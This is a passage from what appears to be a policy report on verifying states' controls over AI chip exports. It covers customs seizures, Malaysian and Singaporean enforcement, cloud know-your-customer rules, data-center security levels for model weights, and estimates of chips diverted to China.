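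Singapore ranked fifth in the index and Malaysia fortieth, yet BIS now treats both as diversion risks. Taiwan, which BIS put in its top group in 2025, ranked 62nd, although Albright and colleagues warn that its disputed status makes it hard to rank. One explanation for the mismatch is that the index uses data from 2022 and 2023 and mainly concerns nuclear trade. Another is that a country's exposure to smuggling differs from the quality of its controls. Albright and colleagues list Singapore and Malaysia as countries of transshipment concern despite their high scores. A busy port attracts smugglers however good its customs service is, and a government can't change its country's location. Promotion criteria should therefore measure controls against the traffic they have to handle.

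### The "comparable" test under AUKUS

The US government has applied a simpler test to two allies, Australia and the United Kingdom, for weapons instead of chips. Its International Traffic in Arms Regulations require permission to export most military goods and technology. Earlier treaties with the two allies eased this requirement but left out some defense goods, according to the Congressional Research Service. After the three countries formed the AUKUS security partnership in 2021, Congress offered the allies a wider exemption in a defense act that President Biden signed on December 22, 2023.

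The act required each ally to have export controls "comparable" to those of the United States and to give American entities a similar exemption from its own rules. An older provision of US arms-export law, on exemptions for friendly countries, gives some indication of what "comparable" means. It lists US approval before goods go on to a third country, binding commitments from end users, a watchlist, shared trade records for US investigators, and a control list that covers the exempted goods. None of these elements sets a level of staffing, inspections or prosecutions.

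The act gave the decision to the president, and the State Department reported it to Congress. In April 2024 State did not certify either country, and the Federal Times reported that the senior Republican on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee objected to the delay. On August 15 State found both countries' systems comparable. The exemption began on September 1, a little over eight months after Biden signed the act, according to Bloomberg's *US Eases Export Controls for Aukus Alliance With Australia, UK* (2024).

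Australia had long argued that its controls were comparable to those of the United States. The United States Studies Centre's *AUKUS assessing defence trade control reforms in Australia and the United States* recounts how Congress and the administration still made the exemption conditional on reform, and Australia then changed its law. The condition evidently worked as an incentive. But a reform only months old can't have produced much of an enforcement record, so the State Department must have relied on the text of the new laws and on decades of trust. That was probably reasonable for Australia, but for a state without such a history, an assessor would need to see the new law in use.

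Two features are worth copying. The allies knew who would decide and what the two conditions were, which is more than BIS has told Indonesia. The reward could be partial, since State kept an Excluded Technologies List of items that still need a license. One member of Congress complained that this list was far too long, according to Export Compliance Daily's *New AUKUS Defense Trade Exemption to Take Effect Sept. 1* (2024). The complaint also shows a risk in letting the exporting government certify its own partners. Defense companies and their supporters in Congress wanted the allies certified, and a government concerned about trade and alliances may find it hard to keep refusing.

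### Malaysia's permit and Singapore's fraud charges

On July 14, 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry announced that all exports, transshipments and transits of high-performance US-origin AI chips would need a permit, effective immediately (Bernama, *MITI Imposes Permit Requirement On US-Origin AI Chip Exports, Transshipments*). The announcement alone does not show whether the requirement stopped chips from being diverted through Malaysia.

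The directive is much narrower. The ministry issued it under the "catch-all" section of Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act, which covers goods that are not on the control list but might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), on a plain reading an exporter must give 30 days' notice only if it knows or has reason to suspect such a use. A trader who sends servers to a Chinese company to train a chatbot could argue that no notice was required. The law firm left open whether the ministry would still demand notice in every case.

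The directive is broader than the announcement in that it applies to chips from any country. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia Introduces New Export Control Directive for Advanced AI Chips* also notes that its chip definitions largely follow the American ones, including the threshold of 4,800 TPP. A permit application must include a re-export license from the country the chips came from. If every exporter needed a permit, this requirement would be powerful and would take little effort to enforce, since smugglers could not produce the license. But the exporters most likely to lack a license can now avoid applying by claiming to suspect nothing.

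On paper, a person who knowingly breaks the rule faces up to ten years in prison, and a company faces a fine of up to 20 million ringgit, about $4.7 million at the time. The smuggling network that Gomes describes moved at least $160 million worth of chips, so the prison term is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine.

The Sun's *Malaysia requires permits for US-origin AI chip exports to tighten regulations* reports that Malaysian officials described the directive as a way to fill a gap while they considered adding the chips to the Strategic Items List. Listing the chips would close the loophole, because listed goods need a permit whatever use the exporter suspects. Malaysia had earned 198 of 200 points for legislation in the Peddling Peril Index, the same as the United States, before it had any rule aimed at these chips. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*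 (2026) reports that the government said in November 2026 that data centers must comply with US chip rules, but this concerns obeying American law. Evidence of Malaysian enforcement would be the chips' addition to the list, the number of notices and refusals since July 2025, and the outcome of any investigation.

In February 2025, Singapore's prosecutors charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had misled suppliers about the end users of servers that the government suspected contained Nvidia chips. The servers had gone on to Malaysia. The charges show that Singapore's police will investigate chip traders and that its prosecutors will take a case to court, which a score for legislation cannot establish.

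The Singapore fraud charges are weaker evidence about export control, because US license requirements are not Singaporean law and prosecutors had to use ordinary fraud law. A fraud case needs a deceived victim, and there would have been none if the supplier had known where the servers were going and sold them anyway. AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026) reported that in November 2026 Singapore's ministries said they "do not condone" companies using the country to evade other states' export controls, and that they would act against those who break Singapore's own laws. The promise to act does not cover all such evasion, because a deal can violate US rules without breaking any law in Singapore.

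An assessor should therefore give Singapore credit for investigating, and ask what it could charge if everyone in the deal were complicit. A domestic offense of exporting listed AI chips without a permit would cover that case. The assessor should also consider the eventual verdicts and whether the authorities are as vigorous in pursuing larger companies such as Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud provider under scrutiny over possible diversion.

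### What a rise in seizures means

The number of illegal chip shipments that customs officers seize is the number smugglers attempt multiplied by the share caught, so an assessor who sees only seizures can't work out either. If seizures rise from six one year to twelve the next, smugglers may have tried twice as often, or officers may have caught twice the share.

Knowing the number of inspections helps a little in explaining a rise in illegal shipments found. If officers found 4 in 200 inspections and then 8 in 400, the rate stayed at 2 percent, and the increase probably reflects more inspections. If they instead found 8 in the second 200, either smuggling rose or they got better at choosing which crates to open. Officers can distinguish between these by choosing some shipments at random. Better targeting doesn't affect how often random inspections find something, so a rise in that rate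 suggests more smuggling.

Random inspection works badly when smuggling is rare. If one shipment in a thousand is illegal, 300 random inspections have about a three-in-four chance of finding nothing illegal. Officers would have to choose at random from a much smaller group, such as shipments heavy and valuable enough to contain AI servers.

Test shipments are a more direct way to measure the share of smuggled shipments that customs officers catch. If an inspection team sends 20 disguised shipments through a port and officers stop 14, the estimated share is 70 percent. If the same officers seized 7 real shipments that year, smugglers probably made about 10 attempts. With only 20 tests, the true share could plausibly be between 46 and 88 percent, which implies 8 to 15 attempts. The estimate also assumes that the testers hide servers about as well as smugglers do. Even so, it is far more informative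 than the seizure count alone.

An assessor should also ask how each case began. Seizures that follow a tip from Washington are evidence of cooperation, while those that begin with a customs officer's own suspicion are evidence of detection. For prosecutions, the assessor should count referrals received, cases opened, charges and convictions, and record each defendant's role. A state that received nine referrals, investigated all nine, charged three organizers and published its reasons for closing the other six has a better record than one that convicted thirty truck drivers. The assessor can then check these records against independent estimates of how many chips go missing.

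### Can small states afford this?

A government with a few dozen trade officials might reasonably object that only rich countries can run such a system. The index gives this objection some support. Of the 86 countries that Albright and colleagues grouped as having little capacity to supply sensitive goods and little role in transshipment, only six earned half the available points.

All six, however, are small: Andorra, Bahrain, Macedonia, Mauritius, Montenegro and Uruguay. Malta came 17th overall, one place above Japan. It benefits from the EU's shared export-control regulation and control list, and the index gives credit for laws and memberships that cost little. Malta's score suggests that income and access to other countries' rules matter more than population, though it doesn't prove that Maltese officers would find a hidden server.

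The cost also depends on what the state has to control. A country with two data centers and little transit trade may have only a handful of relevant shipments a month. It can copy another country's chip definitions, as Malaysia did, and ask foreign engineers to help classify unusual hardware. It needs its own legal power to seize shipments and prosecute their owners, but few people to exercise that power. At an assumed $30,000 each, 50,000 chips would cost $1.5 billion. A one-time fee of 0.1 percent would raise $1.5 million, enough to pay 20 officials $75,000 each for a year.

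Small trading hubs are a harder case, because their ports handle far more cargo than their economies need. They also earn more from that trade, so it is fair to expect them to spend some of the income on policing it.

The regime can set its remaining standards as rates and deadlines instead of totals, since a country that receives twenty shipments a year could not meet a requirement to inspect fifty. For example, it could require every state to inspect a fifth of relevant shipments, answer every foreign referral within a month and admit inspectors within a week. These requirements apply equally to a ministry with five export-control officers and one with five hundred.

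## Testing data centers: who rents the chips and how sites are secured

A country can keep all its controlled chips inside its borders and still let a barred company use them. A developer in Shanghai that can't import AI servers can rent some in Johor, send its training data over the internet and download the finished model. This is called remote access, meaning that a customer uses chips over a network without ever possessing them. To test how well a state controls it, an assessor has to read customer records instead of shipping records.

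### Why US rules allowed it

The gap dates from January 2009, when BIS concluded that US export rules did not cover a company supplying computing power through the cloud. BIS repeated this view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It also held that a foreigner who ran a program on an American server had not received an export, as long as they could not download the program and got no code, license key or controlled technology. On this view, a cloud customer receives only the results of a computation, but those results can now include the weights of an AI model, which may be worth more to the customer than the chips.

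The license requirement that BIS introduced in 2023 for companies from arms-embargoed countries covered chip sales but not rentals. A Chinese company's Singaporean subsidiary could not buy an H100 without a license, but it could rent a thousand from a nearby data center. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by August 2026 a US agency was mapping how Chinese AI companies were renting chips this way. A Chinese model called Kimi K3 had drawn attention to the practice.

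Even the rule on sales confused people. Greenberg Traurig's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* (2026) explains that in January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved part of the 2023 requirement into the section of the regulations that held the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licensing. When BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule four months later, companies could easily have thought that the older requirement had lapsed too. In guidance of May 31, 2026, BIS (2026) confirmed that it had not lapsed, but allowed bona fide data center operators to keep using the chips they had. An assessor may therefore find chips acquired in the intervening year whose owner honestly believed that they didn't need a license, and it would be unfair to treat this as evidence of smuggling.

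The AI Diffusion Rule would have dealt with rentals mainly through the certificates it required from buyers in the top group of countries. According to a summary on the legal news site JD Supra, BIS would have required the certificate before the first shipment for orders that took the total above 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s.

### What the November 2026 rule covers

The Bureau of Industry and Security controls chips according to how the data center will use them, but it has still not declared that renting out a chip is an export. An exporter now needs a license if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that will provide "significant" compute to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. Officials decide these license applications case by case. Under US export rules, "knowledge" includes awareness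 of a high probability, and officials can infer it when an exporter deliberately avoids asking.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. The number of chips that adds up to depends on the model. Using Nvidia's published speeds:

| Chip | Trillion operations per second × bit length | TPP per chip | Chips at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | 989 × 16 | 15,824 | 12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 |
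| B200 (2024) | 2,250 × 16 | 36,000 | 12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 |
| Rubin (2026) | 35,000 × 4 | 140,000 | 12,000,000 ÷ 140,000 ≈ 86 |

Nvidia sells Rubin chips in racks of 72, so one rack falls just below the limit and two are far above it. (Nvidia also quotes a higher speed, 50,000, for running finished models. If BIS counted that speed, the limit would be 60 chips and a single rack would exceed it.)

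A customer just below the threshold could use 758 H100s. Running for 90 days at 40 percent of their top speed, these chips would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is more than the 10²⁴ at which Trager and colleagues suggested that states should license a model, but far less than the 10²⁶ at which the AI Diffusion Rule controlled model weights. The same chips would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶. The threshold therefore blocks frontier training fairly well but leaves room for training smaller models and for a good deal of commercial use of finished ones.

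A provider can't avoid the limit by dividing a customer's chips among several buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds up the compute in "linked" data centers, meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single whole. But a customer can still rent from several unconnected providers. If it rents 700 H100s from each of five, it has 3,500 chips and no provider has crossed the threshold. Training one large model across unconnected sites is difficult, but running a finished model for millions of users across them is easy. The research firm SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese developers may respond to the rule by training at home and running their models overseas, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Detecting a customer that splits its rentals requires comparing all the providers' records, which the host government is best placed to do.

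The control also applies after a chip is sold. If a data center starts providing more than the threshold to Chinese customers two years after it opened, the operator needs a license then, even if it bought the chips second-hand. The control still covers US-made chips that a foreign manufacturer builds into its own servers, however small their share of the server's value.

One large exemption covers commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that online retailers and social media companies show their users. These need no license because BIS considers them less dangerous. But a company can use the same chips to rank videos and train a language model on the same day, and verifying what a chip is doing is still an unsolved technical problem. An assessor should ask providers what evidence they accept for the exemption. A signed statement from the customer is weak evidence.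 Logs are considerably better if they show thousands of short jobs that rise and fall with shoppers' waking hours, because a training run usually keeps many chips busy together for weeks.

Data centers that were already over the threshold must get a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions", according to BIS. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or canceled since the rule came out. The figure doesn't separate delays from cancellations, so it is unclear how much of the business will go ahead once companies have licenses. Assessors can use the deadline as a test by asking every large operator in Malaysia or Thailand in March 2027 whether it applied for a license, dropped the customers or rearranged its sites to stay below the limit, and then checking whether the host government already knew the answers.

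### US proposals on cloud customers

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a cloud provider to establish who its customers are, who owns them and, in some schemes, what they do with the compute. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed KYC rules that would have required American providers to verify foreign customers' identities and report foreigners who trained large AI models that could be used in cyberattacks. Commerce had not finalized the rules when the Biden administration ended a year later, and President Trump then revoked the executive order on which the AI training reports were based.

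In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a separate measure to address the legal gap, the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote use of a restricted item as it controls shipments. BIS cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 for the November rule instead, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

BIS has been adding customer checks to its export rules. Under its January 2026 policy on chips for China and Macau, the recipient must use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep out unauthorized remote users. The policy, published in the Federal Register, also requires applicants to list any remote users who are in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. The November rule requires data centers, foreign chip factories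 and exporters to investigate their customers, including who owns them directly or indirectly.

These are duties under American law, so a state that wants promotion needs a law of its own. A regulator in Jakarta can't fine a data center for breaking the American rules, just as prosecutors in Singapore could not charge anyone with violating US license requirements.

### What a national KYC law needs

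| Part of the law | What it should require | A version that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Company documents and a responsible person, which the provider verifies with an independent source | An email address and a credit card |
| Beneficial ownership | The people who own or control the customer through every layer, and the headquarters of any ultimate parent | The name of the immediate shareholder |
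| Thresholds | Basic checks on all business customers and fuller ones above a set TPP, counting related accounts together | A limit for each account |
| Records | Ownership documents, chips reserved, hours used and source of payment, for at least five years | Invoices |
| Reporting | Notice to a named agency, within days, of large customers and suspicious applicants | Answers to questions, if anyone asks |
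| Penalties | Fines that rise with the value of the contract, and loss of the data center's license | A small fixed fine |
| Privacy | Routine access to records about use, but a court order before anyone reads customers' data | No limits, or secrecy rules that block every disclosure |

Beneficial ownership is the hardest of these to write well. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60 percent of a company in Dubai, which owns 60 percent of one in Singapore, which owns 60 percent of the customer. Multiplying the shares gives 21.6 percent (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), which is below the 25 percent that many anti-money-laundering rules use to define an owner. Yet the Chinese company can outvote the other shareholders at each step and decide what the customer does. The law has to cover control as well as percentages. It should also cover individuals, because a rule about parent companies may miss a customer owned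 by one person in Beijing.

BIS has hesitated over how far its restrictions should follow ownership. In September 2025 it extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to businesses at least half owned by those companies. Two months later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended the change until November 9, 2026, or later if BIS prolongs the suspension. A foreign legislature that copied the American definition could have had to rewrite its law twice.

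The reporting threshold should be much lower than the level of computing capacity the regulator is concerned about. If providers report every customer that rents more than 1,200,000 TPP (about 76 H100s), which is a tenth of the US threshold of 12,000,000, a customer would have to rent from at least ten providers to reach the US threshold without appearing in any report. The law should also make providers record how many hours each customer rents the chips. TPP measures only capacity, so a customer that rents 700 H100s for three years looks smaller than one that rents 800 for a weekend, although it gets several hundred times as much computing.

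Penalties have to be large relative to a provider's revenue. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, a provider renting out 758 H100s would take in about $1.1 million a month and could treat a $50,000 fine as a minor expense.

There are good reasons to limit what officials see. Hospitals and banks rent chips too, and a government that can read everything on the country's servers is a danger to its own citizens. Such access also makes foreign developers less willing to keep their models there. A regulator mostly needs to know who paid, how many chips they used at once and for how long, and it can learn this without reading the customer's data. An American assessor who reads a Malaysian provider's customer list also learns things that would interest the provider's American competitors, so it may be better to give this work to auditors whom both governments accept, and to let them read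 the files on site without taking copies.

### Auditing the files

A know-your-customer (KYC) law is little evidence that providers comply with it. To check, an assessor can start with a random sample of each provider's customer files. If one file in twenty is defective, a sample of 59 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one. A clean sample of that size is therefore decent evidence that most of the provider's files are in order.

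As with smuggled shipments, though, random checks easily miss rare cases. If two of a provider's 2,000 customers are fronts for barred companies, a random sample of 59 files has only about a 6 percent chance of including at least one of them. The assessor should therefore read the files of all the largest customers and sample the rest at random. This is manageable because compute is usually concentrated. A data center with 20,000 H100s has room for at most 26 customers with 758 or more chips each.

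Both methods can miss a customer whom the provider leaves out of the records. The assessor can check for this by working backwards from the machines, choosing a rack, a date and a time and asking who was using it. The provider should be able to show a job log, a contract, an ownership file and a payment that all match. Electricity bills offer an easy cross-check. If a provider claims that 60 percent of its chips were rented while its power use was close to the maximum, it should explain the discrepancy.

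An assessor can use test customers to check whether providers' staff would turn anyone away. The assessor can set up companies with Chinese parents hidden behind two layers of ownership, and have them ask several providers for 1,000 chips each. The national regulator should already be running such tests. Its results are more useful to an assessor than one outside exercise because they would show how often it tests, which providers failed and whether any paid a penalty.

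### Shell companies

These measures may be useless against a competent opponent, since anyone can register a shell company and hire a local director to sign the forms. For *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2012) posed as customers and sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 company-formation firms in 182 countries. Of the firms that replied, 48 percent did not ask for proper identification and 22 percent asked for no identity documents. International standards already required identity checks in most of these countries.

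Large chip rentals are harder to hide than shell companies. A shell company costs a few hundred dollars and leaves hardly any trace, whereas renting 758 H100s for a year costs about $13 million at the price assumed above. A customer with no staff or products stands out when it spends that much on computing. The law can require providers to refuse any large customer whose ownership they can't verify, so that the customer has to prove who owns it and the provider doesn't have to find out.

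This would not stop a well-funded front that has an office, engineers and a plausible product. Even a large buyer's nationality can be unclear. The cloud provider Megaspeed operates from Singapore, but Johnson describes it as a Chinese company and cites reports of $12 billion in deals between it and Nvidia. Its nationality could determine whether sellers needed a license to supply it. If officials and journalists can't agree on Megaspeed's nationality, a salesperson in Johor will do no better with a smaller buyer.

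KYC should aim to make barred companies rent in small amounts, at higher prices and with a real risk that someone will later find the records. Expecting it to catch the best-prepared intelligence service would be unreasonable. States should earn credit for refusing customers whose owners can't be verified and for acting quickly on new information about a customer. They shouldn't lose their tier because one skilled front company got through, unless they ignored warnings about it.

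### Conditions for validated data centers

Knowing who rents the chips does not stop a burglar, a hacker or a bribed technician from copying a model's weights. The most useful official precedent for securing sites is the validated end user program run by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (BIS, 2024) opened the program to data centers in October of that year. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, operators had to meet strict physical and cyber security requirements before BIS approved them.

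BIS developed the requirements further in the AI Diffusion Rule, where they fell into five broad areas.

- **Physical security.** Operators had to control entry to the site and detect intruders. The fifteen-minute response to alarms belongs here.
- **Cyber security.** The starting point was FedRAMP High, the strictest set of controls that the US government applies to commercial cloud services holding its unclassified data. It contains roughly 400 separate controls, on matters such as passwords, encryption and logs.
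- **Personnel.** Operators had to vet the staff who could reach the chips or the systems that ran them.
- **Ownership.** A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in an arms-embargoed country or Macau could not qualify.
- **Reporting.** Approved companies had to keep BIS informed about their chips and accept visits from US officials.

BIS has since discarded the rule, but a designer could reuse most of these conditions because an outsider can check them. For example, an inspector can trigger an alarm and time the guards' response. Staff vetting is harder to check because in many countries private companies have no right to see criminal records, so the state has to run the checks itself. The ownership condition protects against buyers with conflicting loyalties but does little to prevent theft, because a thief can bribe a technician at either an American or a Malaysian company.

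The Bureau of Industry and Security also gave companies until January 15, 2026, to comply with three of the nineteen guidelines for data centers, eight months longer than for most of the rule, which suggests that these conditions were demanding. A national law would need similar transition periods, especially in places where few engineers have secured a building to this standard.

### RAND's five security levels

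*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), published by the research organization RAND, defines five security levels by the kind of attack each should be able to defeat. Operators can then see which attacks a site should withstand, whereas a list of controls only specifies what to install.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
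| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state cyber agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

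The budgets understate the threat at the two highest levels, because states also have spies, existing access to networks and the legal power to intercept communications. In 2024 Nevo and colleagues judged that no developer could yet reach level 5, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

The levels suit a tiered regime because governments can match them to what a site contains. Level 2 is enough for a university cluster that trains weather models. Level 3 is a reasonable minimum for a data center that holds a foreign developer's valuable weights. The most capable models need at least level 4, because foreign intelligence agencies have strong reasons to want them.

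Testing becomes much harder as the levels rise. At level 3, an assessor can hire a team to attack the site. Ten professionals for several months might cost $1 million, about 0.3 percent of the price of 10,000 chips at an assumed $30,000 each. A failed attack is only modest evidence of good security, since a second team might have got in. No private company can imitate an attack at level 4, because it can't lawfully tap a country's telephone network or threaten an engineer's relatives. The assessor must instead rely on inspecting the design and on whatever intelligence agencies are willing to share.

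A site also can't reach a high security level on its own. The operator controls the building, the network and the technicians, but the developer renting the chips decides how to store the model weights and which of its employees may access them. Guards at a data center in Johor can't protect the weights if the developer's password leaks in San Francisco. A certificate should specify the operator's duties and the developer's, and the host state should be responsible only for the operator's.

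The host government may itself try to steal the model weights. It has police, courts and usually an intelligence service, and it can order the operator to give it access to the site. A certificate from the government's own security agency offers no protection against this, so at level 4 and above the assessors have to come from outside. Developers can reduce the risk by encrypting the weights with keys they hold abroad, but on ordinary hardware someone with enough access to a running machine may still be able to extract the weights.

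### From sites to a national criterion

If an assessor has results for every data center in a country, a designer could use any of three obvious measures to turn them into a judgment about the state.

The first is a licensing law. The state requires every data center above a certain size to hold a license, sets the security conditions, inspects the sites and can close those that fail. This test is fair because it measures what the government itself controls, and a country with only one data center can pass. But a state can also issue licenses without inspecting any sites, so the law should count only together with inspection reports and some evidence that sites had to make repairs.

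A second measure is the share of national compute in certified sites. If 45,000 of a country's 50,000 chips are in certified buildings, the share is 90 percent. This measure works well for remote access, where the harm grows with the number of chips in use. But it gives governments an incentive to undercount, since they can raise the share by leaving out the 5,000 uncertified chips at a military research institute. The total should therefore come from independent checks on where chips are rather than from operators' own reports.

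For theft of weights, the share of well-secured sites can be badly misleading, because a thief needs only one copy and will look for the easiest place to get it. If a developer stores a model at five sites, each with an independent 2 percent chance of a successful theft in a given year, the chance that someone steals the model from at least one of them is 9.6 percent (1 − 0.98⁵). If security lapses at one site and its risk rises to 20 percent, the overall chance rises to 26 percent (1 − 0.98⁴ × 0.8), even though four of the five sites, or 80 percent, are still well secured.

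Judging a country by its weakest site makes sense if the rule covers only the sites where developers may store valuable weights. If it covered every building, a small college with forty chips and a broken lock could block the entire country's promotion, although nobody keeps a frontier model there. The state can decide which sites to put on the list, and a poor country could start with a single well-guarded building.

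A designer could combine the measures as follows, with percentages that are a matter of judgment:

| Promotion to | Licensing | Customer checks | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped access | A law in force, with first inspections complete | Audited KYC at sites holding 70% of national compute | Level 2 at every licensed site, level 3 wherever valuable weights are stored |
| Open access | Several years of inspections, with published results | Audited KYC at sites holding 95% | Level 3 at every large site, level 4 wherever the most capable models are stored |

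The remaining 5 percent in the last row allows for new buildings and small research clusters. In a country with 50,000 H100s, that share would still be 2,500 chips, more than three times the US threshold for significant compute, so the regulator should at least know who owns them.

### The promoting states' own data centers

Governments that have to meet these standards will ask whether American and European data centers meet them too, and some of the evidence is embarrassing. Findley and colleagues found that firms in rich countries, including the United States, were more willing to set up untraceable companies than firms in well-known tax havens. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from a new duty to report their owners to the government. If no developer could reach level 5 in 2024, requiring it of Indonesia would have amounted to refusing Indonesia access under the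 guise of a technical standard. BIS acknowledged in the AI Diffusion Rule that some risk of theft or diversion remains even with a validated company in an allied country with robust export controls.

Even if data centers in Virginia are also insecure, security standards for a new site in Johor are still useful, because each new site adds to the total risk that a model is stolen. But insecurity at home would limit what the promoting states can reasonably ask. They can defend a rule that a new site must be at least as secure as the sites where the same model already runs, because that rule compares buildings regardless of country. To apply it honestly, they would have to let the same assessors attack a few of their own data centers and publish the scores. If the American sites scored level 2, the regime could require level 2 everywhere and set a date for reaching level 3, or it could keep the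 most valuable weights out of all sites until they improved.

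## Measuring diversion

A state's laws, prosecutions and customer files show how it tries to prevent diversion, but not how many chips it loses. Counts of reported cases don't reliably measure losses either, because a state that has never reported a missing chip may have lost none or may never have looked. To judge a clean record, an assessor has to know how many chips inspectors looked for, who chose those chips, and how likely the inspectors were to notice a loss.

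### Known cases, suspected cases and estimates

A diversion is known when a court has convicted someone, a participant has confessed, or an inspector has established that chips are missing. It is only suspected while the evidence consists of charges, an open investigation or strange trade figures. Estimated totals come from models and are meant to include undiscovered cases as well.

Much of the public evidence concerns suspected cases. The US Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said in a joint statement that prosecutors under the Trump administration had charged 17 people, in six investigations, over the alleged smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors. For *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) searched Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records, and documented 50 shipments worth $13.4 million. That is about 450 chips at an assumed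 $30,000 each, and Kondi thinks the figure almost certainly understates the total.

Trade statistics suggest much more diversion. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared the two countries' records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smuggling would produce such a gap, because the seller in Malaysia has more reason to lie on a customs form than the buyer in China. But there are innocent explanations too. Countries often record imports by where the goods were made and exports by where they go next, so a server built in Malaysia and shipped through Hong Kong can be recorded by China as an import from Malaysia and by Malaysia as an export to Hong Kong.

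Several groups have estimated total diversion. In 2025, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist combined open-source evidence with a probabilistic model, according to *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), a release from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Their paper (CNAS 2025) attributes part of the uncertainty to BIS's lack of resources. The research group Epoch AI later built its own model from indictments, press reports and evidence of resale. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026) cites another estimate, and *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman 2026) gives one in units of electrical power, based on SemiAnalysis's own data.

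| Estimate | Period | Amount smuggled into China |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS, June 2025 | 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, median about 140,000 |
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | Through 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents (90% confidence), median 660,000 |
| Cited by Tavenner, October 2026 | 2024–2025 | More than 450,000 chips |
| Nanos and colleagues, December 2026 | Not specified | More than 1.5 gigawatts of chips |

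An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100. The estimates use different units and periods, so they disagree less than they seem to. If an H100 needs about a kilowatt, 1.5 gigawatts would run 1.5 million of them, which is near the top of Epoch AI's range. Indictments and press reports account for nearly 300,000 of Epoch AI's H100-equivalents, roughly the bottom of the range, and the rest is inferred. The median would be about a third of China's total compute, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. That median leaves out chips that Chinese customers rent abroad. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) thinks smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute.

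These totals are good evidence that existing checks miss a great deal of diversion, but poor evidence against any particular state, because they measure how much reached China, not how much of it was diverted from Malaysia, Singapore or Brazil.

### Ten checks that could start within a year

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes ten checks that could begin within about a year. Six cover where chips are, two cover who gets them, and two cover what they are used for. In the table, "auditor" means an independent company that BIS would accredit.

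| Check | Who performs it | Cost | Readiness | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where: export documents | Exporter, auditor or BIS | Staff time, much of which software could save | Close to current practice | Forged papers, later resale |
| Where: on-site inspections | BIS or auditor | High, for staff and travel | In use | Staged equipment, chips moved after the visit |
| Where: fixed cameras | BIS or auditor | Lower than a visit | Needs some adaptation | Faked or staged video |
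| Where: guided video tours | BIS or auditor, with site staff | Lower than a visit | Needs some adaptation | Faked or staged video |
| Where: random return requests | BIS or auditor picks chips, owner ships them | Secure storage and trained staff at embassies | New, needs a chip registry | Substituted chips, chips not in the registry |
| Where: response-delay checks | Chipmaker builds the system, exporter or user runs it | Under $1 million once, then $2.5–12.5 million a year | New | Chips in transit or storage, manipulated signals |
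| Who: deeper customer checks | Exporter, auditor or screening company | High unless automated | In use | Well-hidden owners, changes after the sale |
| Who: audits of those checks | Auditor, with review by BIS | Auditors' and officials' time | Needs some adaptation | Customers the exporter leaves out |
| What for: comparison with the customer's business | Auditor | Research in local records | Needs some adaptation | Front companies with a plausible business |
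| What for: audits of compute supplied | Cloud provider, then auditor or BIS | Reports from logs and bills twice a year | New | Work split among providers |

Only the response-delay checks have a cost estimate in dollars. The top of that range, $12.5 million a year, is only about the price of 420 chips at $30,000 each. Avellar and Grunewald's estimates of the other costs are qualitative, as are their effectiveness ratings. They rate on-site inspections, random returns and response-delay checks "high", meaning difficult to evade, and rate document checks and business comparisons "low".

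The rating for on-site inspections looks generous given a case that Avellar and Grunewald themselves describe. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, alleging that they showed inspectors non-working replicas of servers that had already gone to China. If the allegation is true, an inspector who counted servers and read labels would have reported that everything was in place. Avellar and Grunewald recommend confirming who the company's representatives are and checking that the equipment works. A stronger test is to verify a running chip's identity using the cryptographic key inside it.

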